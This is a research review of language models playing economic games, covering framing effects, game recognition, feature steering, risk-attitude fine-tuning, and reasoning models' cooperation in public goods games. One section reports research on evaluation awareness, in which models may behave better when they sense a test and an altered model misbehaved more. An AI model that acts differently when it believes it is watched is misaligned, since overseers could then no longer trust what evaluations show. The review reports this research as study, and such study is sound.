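Other experiments have found large differences in models' choices between logically equivalent prompts. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The first version emphasised the risk to the individual, and the second emphasised cooperation. Each model answered each version 20 times. One option received 4.3% of answers in the first version and 68.8% in the second. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites two studies in which changing the story around a game, but not its payoffs, changed models' strategies.

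### Recognising the game or the test

Descriptions of these games may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model could answer by reproducing what textbooks recommend or what people usually do. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of the models they tested probably included the published experiments. They add that this doesn't guarantee human-like answers, and that models can also predict the results of experiments published after their training ended.

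A model may recognize a familiar game even when the prompt renames it. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) describes an experiment with 14 models and a game in which two players earn points for picking the same action. The prompt called it only a "partnership game". When the experimenters asked whether the description resembled anything in social science, the models could identify the type of game and predict how play would settle. This shows that they had the relevant knowledge, but they may not recognize the game while playing it if no one asks.

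Some researchers try to keep models from recognising a game by leaving out obvious clues. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that doesn't name the game or mention a prison or a crime. A model could still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs, which match those in an earlier experiment on people.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test for memorisation than changing the names, because a memorised answer should stay the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT played a three-player public goods game with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. A player therefore got back about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 of each unit contributed, so a selfish player should always contribute nothing. All three models cooperated more as the multiplier rose, in both languages tested, so they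 were evidently not just repeating the textbook answer of zero. The result is consistent with generosity that depends on how much a player loses by giving, and it resembles what Isaac, Walker and Thomas found in people.

MoralSim also provides some evidence against simple recall. Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 contributed zero, the textbook answer, in the neutral game, but the contract changed their choices completely. Either they didn't recognise the public goods game in its new setting, or they recognised it and gave the contract more weight. Similar evidence is hard to find for the bomb game, although the version with two bombs could provide it.

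A model might also notice that it is in an experiment, whether or not it knows the game. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it could lead a model to behave better than it otherwise would. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally so that it was less inclined to mention being tested. In some cases, the altered model was more likely to misbehave.

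The same paper searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, in tasks where they could cheat. Such remarks were extremely rare. The true rate of awareness could be higher, because a model can be aware of a test without writing about it.

These results come from tasks that look like real work, whereas the standard prompts for the public goods game and the bomb game begin "Hi, let's play a game." A model doesn't need any special awareness to work out that the water project doesn't exist and that it will never receive the money. Hiding the name of the game wouldn't fix this. A realistic task in which the model has something to share or risk would be a better test.

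### Features inside a model

Experiments on prompts show that a model's choices can change, but they don't show what changes inside it. Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal activity behind generous choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model reads a prompt, each of its 32 layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express each list as a combination of a small number of "features" drawn from millions of possible ones. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.

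The first test was the dictator game, again with $100 to divide. Two prompts differed only in whether they described the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% when described as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, so adding "generous" made little difference.

The next step was to compare the model's internal activity under the two prompts. If h is the list of numbers in a given layer, the difference is

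δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).

Each feature i has a direction d_i, and the product δ · d_i measures how much of the difference δ lies along that direction. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with eight reworded pairs of prompts and kept the features that scored highly, with the same sign, every time. They then selected the top 2,048, about 0.024% of all features.

To test whether these features influenced the choices, the researchers copied feature values from one condition into the other. The most influential features were those more active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, than in quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes. When the model was reading the generous prompt, replacing the values of these reasoning-related features with those from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the values of the features linked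 to quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing those of a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points. The reasoning-related features therefore help to cause the choice.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two groups of classified features, about 650 in all, into one direction that they could add to the model's activity under any prompt:

h' = h + αf, where f = Σ_i Δf_i × d_i.

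Here, Δf_i is the difference in feature i's activity between the generous and selfish prompts, and α sets the strength of the push. This method, known as steering, pushes the model towards its generous state when α is 1 and towards its selfish state when α is −1.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model in the public goods game, using features they had found in a different game. Their prompt described the usual $20 game but referred to a neutral "public account" instead of a water project. Contributions rose when they steered the model towards generosity and fell when they steered it towards selfishness. In the trust game, where a player sends money that is tripled and hopes to get some back, steering towards generosity raised the amount sent from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and steering towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%.

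It is less clear that the features represent altruism. Many of them make the model more likely to produce words such as "zero" and "minimal", or "split", "equal" and "50". Steering towards generosity moved the model's gifts in the dictator game towards an equal split, and steering the other way moved them towards zero. A direction that ran from "nothing" to "half" would produce the same results, which is the midpoint problem again.

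Results from the ultimatum game add to this doubt. When the model had to state the smallest offer it would accept, steering it towards generosity made it demand more for itself. This is easier to explain if the features represent a norm of equal division, or favor numbers closer to half, than if they represent concern for the other player.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether steering simply changes numbers by applying it to three short arithmetic puzzles. The answers hardly changed, but each puzzle has a definite answer, which the model may have given too high a probability for a small amount of steering to change it. In the dictator, public goods and trust prompts, a larger number always meant giving more, so a general shift towards larger numbers would also look like generosity. A better check would be to ask the model how much money it would keep, because steering towards generosity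 should then lower the number.

### Training a model to take more or less risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared prompts with further training as ways to change models' attitudes to risk. They tested six small models from the Llama and Qwen families, including base and instruction-tuned models. They started with a 13-question survey that financial planners use to assess clients. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and various gambles, up to a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher scores indicate more willingness to take risks.

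| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

Under the neutral prompt, all of these models fell in the survey's "average" category. Instruction tuning lowered their scores slightly, but it made the scores much more sensitive to the prompt. Scores under the cautious and aggressive prompts differed by about 10 points for the base version of Llama and 27 for the tuned version.

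The models then chose between pairs of lotteries, and Wang, Li and Chen looked for a utility function that could predict the choices. They tried many types of function and tested each on lotteries they hadn't used to fit it. The best function predicted 93.9% of the instruction-tuned Llama's choices but only 69.6% of the base version's. For a reasoning model based on Llama and DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 60.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

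In the bomb game, a researcher can convert any number of boxes the model chooses into a risk exponent, but the exponent means little if no utility function describes the model's choices. The researcher can't tell from a single choice whether one does.

Wang, Li and Chen next tried to give the models specific attitudes to risk. They chose six target utility functions, ranging from cautious to strongly risk-seeking, and recorded the choices each implied in a set of lotteries. Showing a model up to 40 of these choices in the prompt did not help it match the target in new lotteries. An instruction to be cautious can make a model more cautious, but examples did not get it to a particular degree of caution.

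Further training worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the target's choices, while direct preference optimization trains it to favor the target's choice over the rejected option, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Depending on the model and the target, the models matched the target in 57.6% to 96.7% of new lotteries after fine-tuning and in 84.6% to 98.3% after preference optimization. Preference optimization did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target.

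The new attitudes carried over to lotteries with four options, where preference-trained models matched the target 71% to 94% of the time. On a risk questionnaire, however, the trained models differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. The training used lotteries about money and seems to have mainly changed how the models treat financial risk.

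Wang, Li and Chen didn't try the bomb game. It would be a good further test of the training, because it also involves money but looks quite different from a choice between lotteries. Two of the targets are equivalent to risk exponents of 0.29 and 6, so if the training carried over fully, models with those targets should open about 22 and 86 boxes respectively.

### Is there a tendency to measure?

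It may be a mistake to describe a model as cooperative or cautious if a list of options or a different story can change its choice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) supports this sceptical view. Its experiments varied how prompts for the prisoner's dilemma presented a persona, the instructions and the memory of earlier rounds, and compared four models' cooperation and earnings across the versions. On this view, an average from a single prompt describes the model and prompt together, so researchers should vary the prompt before drawing conclusions about the model.

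People are sensitive to framing too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, who found that describing the same risky options as gains or losses reliably changes people's choices, by an amount that depends on the task. Wang and colleagues mention that Brañas-Garza made people more generous by adding "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions of a game. Despite these effects, economists still describe some people as more generous or more cautious than others.

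The comparison with people answers only part of the objection, because some prompt changes give the player a reason to act differently and others don't. A signed contract is a reason to contribute, so a model that contributes more because of it may still have a stable attitude to promises. Listing the 21 dollar amounts that were already available gives no reason to contribute more or less, so a shift in response to the list looks like measurement error. The sceptical argument is strongest for shifts of this second kind, and a single baseline prompt cannot show how large they are.

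Models could still differ consistently from one another even if each model's level of cooperation depends on the setting. Backmann and colleagues' results can be used to check this for the public goods game. In the privacy and safe-ingredient settings, averaging over both versions of Kate and leaving out the risk of bankruptcy, the same five models rank highest in the same order: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen-3 ranks last in both. The rank correlation between the two settings is about 0.95, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

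The ranking changes more between the neutral game and the privacy setting, where the correlation is about 0.68. Claude falls from first place to fifth, and o3-mini rises from sixth to second. The neutral public goods game therefore predicts moderately well which models will contribute more in a moral setting, but it predicts poorly how much they will contribute. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only nine models.

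Models can differ in how they respond to framing. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* describes a comparison of 20 models in which wording a risky choice as a gain or a loss affected conversational models but not reasoning models. A researcher could build a table for a model like the ones that students filled in for Fischbacher and colleagues, adding the prompt's wording as a variable.

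Some models' choices are much easier to predict from the situation than others'. Backmann and colleagues tested how well four factors together predict a model's choices: the game, the moral setting, the other player's behavior and the risk of bankruptcy. These factors explained 87% of the variation for DeepSeek-R1, 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55% for GPT-4o and only 26% for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1's choices changed drastically from one setting to another, but mostly in a predictable way. Even a researcher who knew the exact situation would often have predicted Llama 3.3's choice badly.

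## Public goods games with reasoning models and with groups of models

In experiments published in 2025, reasoning models usually contributed much less to public goods than ordinary chat models did, and groups of reasoning models earned less. In newer results, however, some recent models contribute nothing even without reasoning, and reasoning can make a model more cooperative in games where cooperating benefits it.

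### Contributing everything or nothing

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each and contribute either all of them or none, so there is no midpoint to choose. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the players, which makes the marginal return 0.5, as in the $20 game. The prompt describes everything else, including any future interaction, as uncertain, and includes no instruction to earn as much as possible.

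The first experiment tested GPT-4o, with 100 trials in each condition. The model contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model has to write a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion. The contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. In the reflection condition, the model saw its first answer again and reconsidered it, which lowered the rate by 57.7%, to about 41%.

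Both techniques do more than add thinking time. The reflection prompt's instruction to "consider the outcomes and respond again" draws attention to the payoffs and may suggest that the first answer was wrong. In one five-step chain that Li and Shirado describe, the model clarified the objective, worked out what would follow from each choice, compared the results, and then allowed for uncertainty and protected its self-interest. Nobody had asked it to protect its self-interest, but a player needs a goal to calculate the best choice, and the model supplied the one that textbooks usually assume.

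The second experiment compared five pairs of models, one in each pair without reasoning and one with it, over 100 trials per game. The table shows how often they cooperated in two games and what share of 100 points they gave away in the dictator game. In each cell, the figure without reasoning comes first.

| Pair | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 50%, 42% |
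| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Thinking | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41%, 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 64%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 10% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison. In the first three pairs, the two models may differ in more than reasoning because the developer trained them separately, but Li and Shirado assume that they share the same foundations. The Claude and Qwen pairs are better tests because thinking is a setting that users can switch on or off. Switching it on lowered Qwen's contributions from 64% to zero but Claude's only from 99% to 93%. Reasoning can therefore make the same model less cooperative, but the size of the effect differed greatly between the two. Claude with thinking contributed about four times as often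 as DeepSeek-V3 without it.

DeepSeek-V3's low rate is surprising because it always gave half in Wang and colleagues' baseline, where it could name any amount. When it had to choose between giving everything and giving nothing, it usually gave nothing. The lack of a middle option may not fully explain the difference, since the prompts were also worded differently.

Li and Shirado's other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish another player, and reasoning affected this less consistently than it affected giving. In one game, the model has given half of its points and its partner has kept everything. The reasoning version punished the partner less often in all five pairs. In another, one player takes points from a second, and the model can give up points to penalise the taker. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 only 59%, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and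 Claude punished slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### Mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1

Li and Shirado also formed groups of four with zero to four copies of o1, filling the other places with GPT-4o. Each mix played 100 games of ten rounds. After every round, the researchers told each player what the others had chosen and what it had earned, but they didn't say how many rounds there would be.

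Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players can gain at most 4,000 points over their endowments in ten rounds. The reported totals appear to be these gains. If so, the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%.

A single o1 player does well at first among GPT-4o players. If the other three contribute and o1 keeps its points, o1 ends the round with 250 points and the others with 150. If all four contribute, each ends with 200. But GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 began to contribute slightly more, but not enough to offset the decline. In groups with two o1 and two GPT-4o players, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

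GPT-4o looks like a conditional cooperator here, unlike the 2023 version of GPT-4. However, its prompt included its own earnings as well as the others' choices, so it could have been responding to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had to solve the same problem in their experiment on people.

### Choosing a group that can punish

For *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation, adapting an experiment on people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round has three steps:

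1. Each player receives 20 tokens and joins either a sanctioning institution or an institution without sanctions.
2. Each player decides how many tokens to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the contributions within each institution by 1.6 and splits the result equally among its members.
3. Members of the sanctioning institution see one another's contributions. They can spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. A token spent on punishment takes three tokens from its target, and a token spent on a reward gives its target one.

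Suppose five players join the sanctioning institution and contribute 20, 20, 15, 15 and 0 tokens. The total of 70 becomes 112, so each member receives 22.4. The free rider has 42.4 tokens, and a player who gave everything has 22.4. The 20 tokens each player gets for sanctions raise these totals to 62.4 and 42.4.

If each of the four contributors then spends two tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 24 and ends with 38.4. The full contributors end with 40.4 and those who gave 15 with 45.4, so free riding now leaves a player with the fewest tokens. Rewards, by contrast, only move tokens from one player to another. If the contributors reward one another equally, their totals don't change, and the full contributors remain 20 tokens behind the free rider.

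Joining the sanctioning institution brought no extra tokens, although the paper describes the sanctioning tokens as a benefit of joining. A sample record shows a player in the other institution also receiving 20 tokens at this stage, and the average payoffs only make sense if everyone did. Each player earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

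The next table gives the averages over all rounds. Free riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
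| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure, and 92.9% of them chose the sanctioning institution by the end. However, they made 1.66 punishments per reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

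The researchers sorted the groups into four types by how their contributions changed. The ordinary models grew more cooperative over time. o1-mini cooperated less and less, left the sanctioning institution and eventually stopped contributing. o3-mini at low and medium effort kept giving fixed amounts such as 10 tokens, again the midpoint. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort alternated between contributing and free riding.

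The average contribution of o3-mini rose with reasoning effort across its three settings, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of more reasoning leading to less cooperation. However, the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, while the others come from five runs each. The high-effort group also earned only about 37 tokens per player per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought each player about 47.5, and punishment apparently accounts for the difference.

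The ordinary models also wrote down reasons for each decision, and the prompt for choosing an institution included the instruction to "reason deeply". GPT-4o still contributed more than two thirds of its tokens. In Li and Shirado's game, chain-of-thought prompting had made it free ride often. Here it played for 15 rounds and could earn rewards, so its written reasoning could also include selfish reasons to contribute.

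GPT-4o also classified the written reasons. Players in increasingly cooperative groups gave reasons about encouraging cooperation 63 percentage points more often than players in increasingly uncooperative groups, who were more likely to appeal to free riding and the textbook solution. The explanations therefore matched the choices, but a model could produce a suitable explanation without having decided for that reason.

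### How contributions change over ten rounds

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o played a game that they knew would last ten rounds. In each round, each copy chose whether to contribute 10 points or keep them. Contribution rates began at roughly 40% to 60% and then declined, much as people's usually do. The decline occurred with all three multipliers (1.1, 2.0 and 2.9), although higher ones kept contributions higher for most of the game. By the last rounds, the players in each group had mostly settled on keeping their points.

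The language of the prompt affected contributions even though the payoffs were identical. Contributions tended to start higher and decline gradually in English, whereas in Vietnamese they often dropped steeply within the first three rounds and ended lower. The researchers suggest that English wording may call up stronger associations with fairness. Poorer understanding of the Vietnamese prompt could also explain the difference. In one Vietnamese version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude appears to have misread the scale of the payoffs and maximised its penalties instead of minimising them.

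These results come from only six to ten runs per model in each condition. The players also had cooperative or selfish personas, and the selfish ones contributed 2% of the time or less. The average contribution level therefore probably reflects the mix of personas as well as the models' own tendencies.

Other groups of models didn't show the decline in contributions seen among people. In Li and Shirado's experiment, the GPT-4o groups contributed almost everything throughout, while the o1 groups stayed near 20%. The cause of the human decline may be missing from groups of copies. If human contributions fall because many people want to give a little less than others, four copies that all give the same amount have no difference to react to. If they fall because confused people learn from their earnings, a model that calculated correctly from the start has nothing to learn. GPT-4o's contributions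 did fall when it had o1 players to react to.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports average payoffs over ten rounds of a public goods game. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, Llama's fell from 5.99 to 5.21, and GPT's stayed between 5.00 and 5.50. Payoffs are an imperfect guide to contributions, because a player can earn more either when the others give more or when the player gives less. Even so, the three models didn't all follow the same downward trend.

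A single model also doesn't always behave the same way in repeated games. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, giving 94% of its tokens. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, which had no sanctions, it cooperated in only 14.3% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and, oddly, in 22.2% after its opponent had defected. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives examples of the same model contributing in rounds 3 and 81 of a public goods game. In round 3, it justified this by the long-term benefit of keeping the others cooperative. So written reasoning can also lead to a contribution when the model expects the game to continue.

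### Missing a shared target

In the standard game, each contribution has the same effect whatever the others give. When a group has to reach a target, one more contribution may make no difference or may decide the outcome for everyone, so a selfish player can have a good reason to contribute.

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which contributions bring no return until the group has passed a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B tended to free ride and its groups stagnated, while Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. Promising specific amounts raised cooperation and made it more stable, but vague slogans helped little. The paper attributes Qwen's failure to its stronger reasoning, but the evidence is weak because it compares two small models from different companies, neither of them a reasoning model in the usual sense. Free riding may also be a miscalculation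 in this game, since the free rider can lose a share of the later profits.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in a game that adds risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out what everyone has left with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

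If all six players give their equal share, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each has a 1 − p chance of keeping 40, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when

40(1 − p) = 20, so p = 1/2.

This is the pivot probability. At a risk of 10%, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, so the group shouldn't try to reach the target. At 90%, it leaves only 4, so reaching the target is far better.

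At high risk, even a selfish player should contribute if the others do. If the risk is 90% and the other five give 20 units each, a player who gives the last 20 needed to reach 120 keeps 20, while one who gives nothing keeps 4 on average. But if the other five give nothing, the player can't reach 120 alone and should also give nothing. So high risk makes cooperation among selfish players possible but doesn't guarantee it.

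The models' contributions hardly depended on the risk. Six copies of the same model played together, and the table shows how many of their 40 units they gave on average. The last three columns come from a more neutral prompt that also said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
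|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the usual prompt, every model except Grok gave about an equal share whenever the risk was above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

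Strong risk aversion could explain why a player contributes at low risk. With the utility function x^r from the bomb game, a player prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40 if

20^r > 0.9 × 40^r,

which requires a risk exponent below about 0.15. Someone with that exponent would open no more than 13 boxes in the bomb game. A researcher could therefore give the same model both games to see whether caution really explains its contributions.

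However, caution can't explain why models contribute when there is no risk. The pool pays nothing back, so a contribution only loses the contributor money. Four of the five models still gave substantial amounts, and they kept contributing when words such as "must" and "disaster" were removed. Stating the selfish goal stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing and considerably reduced Qwen's contributions. With that goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna both gave much more at 90% risk than at 10% and reached about an equal share at 90%.

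When asked separately which strategy had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. But their contributions were almost the same at 10% risk as at 90%, so their failure to adapt wasn't simply a failure to understand the odds. Contributing an equal share looks more like a default response to a shared target than a decision to give up money to avoid a loss. A group of Gemini players reached the target every time, which is ideal when the risk is above the pivot and wasteful when it is below, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

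Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. Most of its players gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Nine rounds at that rate add up to 108, so another 2 units from each player would have reached 120. Giving nothing in the last round is the selfish choice in an ordinary public goods game, but here it was a mistake even for a selfish player. At 90% risk, it saves 2 units but leaves the player with 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 units on average, instead of a certain 20. This version of Qwen had no thinking mode, so extended reasoning can't have caused the failure.

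One such player can make an otherwise reliable group fail. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Grok gave so much that its groups could make up the shortfall. It also kept contributing after success was certain, giving an average of 16.2 units past that point when grouped with five programmed players who always gave 4. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may have come from poor arithmetic.

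Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users copied whichever models earned more. Within any group, the player who contributes least earns most, so copying within a single group favoured Qwen. Groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. When a larger population formed new groups at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A model's advantage over its groupmates is therefore a poor guide to how well a population of such models would do.

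### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Li and Shirado's paired comparisons are good evidence that reasoning reduced contributions in several models from 2024 and 2025. They compare the result to an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. This suggests that giving is spontaneous and that deliberation makes players greedier, though later human studies have had mixed results. Reasoning may instead reduce mistakes. A selfish player's mistakes in the standard game look like generosity, so a player who thinks for longer and makes fewer of them will appear greedier without having become more selfish.

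If reasoning mainly improves the calculation, it should increase cooperation wherever cooperating pays. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is better for both the player and the partner. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 100% of the time, while the older non-reasoning models misunderstood the game. Each model had only one run per condition, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency of reasoning models to defect.

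*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* offers similar evidence. Almost all of its nine models defected in an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt reported how similar the other player was, six of them moved from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. In theory, a sufficiently similar player is likely to make the same choice, which gives a model a selfish reason to cooperate. More reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to this theory, so reasoning supported cooperation here.

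*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, presents the strongest challenge to the idea that reasoning causes free riding. It tested six models on four games, including a three-player public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. In single-round games, the five newer models almost always defected, including two that weren't reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with reasoning and when it had to answer without giving any reasons. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, but it still free rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

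The prompts in *CoopEval* told each model to maximise its own points, which makes free riding the correct answer in a single round. Li and Shirado's prompt left the goal open, so the two results are compatible. Newer models may find the selfish solution without a long chain of reasoning once the prompt gives them a selfish goal, while older models needed the reasoning to adopt that goal or to find the solution. The goal also had a large effect in Huynh and colleagues' results, where one sentence about the player's own payoff reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk from about half of its endowment to almost nothing.

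Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that a selfish player could gain by cooperating. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Version of the games | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with partners' records and their earlier partners' records | 0.23 |
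| New partners each round, with partners' own records only | 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts to pay one another depending on their choices | 0.80 |

The models most often justified their choices by their own payoff, including when they cooperated, but they didn't always calculate well. In the public goods game, each player earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free rider earns 2. When the partners stayed the same, the game had a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average. If the others contribute until someone free rides and then stop for good, contributing throughout earns 7.5 points on average and free riding from the start earns 6. Yet GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free rode in the first round. They may have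 expected the others to do the same, or they may have treated a repeated game as if it had one round.

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models have instead learned to treat social situations as contests, because developers often train and test reasoning on tasks where one side wins. A prompt could also encourage this. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for example, each player's record included its rank. But there is little direct evidence for this explanation. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasons, competitiveness almost never appeared. Those reasons may be incomplete, but a wish to beat the other players should have appeared more often if it were the main cause.

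Differences in training probably explain much of the remaining variation. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the differences in cooperation than its reasoning ability did. Switching on thinking changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by no more than about two percentage points. But the versions without thinking also wrote some text before choosing, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, so an ordinary model could have learned the selfish answer without working it out itself.

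A better test would give current models Li and Shirado's all-or-nothing game with no stated goal, at marginal returns of 0.5 and 1.5, with reasoning off and then on. If reasoning mainly helps a model calculate its own best payoff, turning it on should lower contributions at 0.5 and raise them at 1.5. If reasoning makes the model play to finish ahead of the others, contributions should fall at both returns.

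## Whether the bomb game agrees with other tests of risk-taking

If players have stable attitudes to risk, different tests should rank them in much the same order. For example, someone who opens few boxes in the bomb game should also avoid risky investments. However, people's results agree only weakly from one test to another. Some language models have kept a more consistent order than people across several tasks, but those tasks did not include the bomb game.

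### How well the tests agree for people

Any choice can be converted into the risk exponent that would explain it, so even tests that look quite different can be compared. In *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods*, Crosetto and Filippin (2015) gave 350 people in Jena either the bomb game or one of three other tests. The last column of the table shows how many boxes a player with the median exponent would open in the bomb game.

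| Test | Median risk exponent | Equivalent in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb game, 20 cents per box | 0.66 | 40 |
| Divide €4 between a safe account and an investment that pays 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with equal chances | 0.75 | 43 |
| Choose the safer or riskier lottery in each of ten pairs | 0.45 | 31 |
| Choose one of five lotteries, from a certain €4 to an even chance of €12 or nothing | 0.07 | 7 |

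The four groups rated their own willingness to take risks almost equally, at 5.0 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. One group is therefore unlikely to have been far more cautious than another, so the tests must have produced most of the difference.

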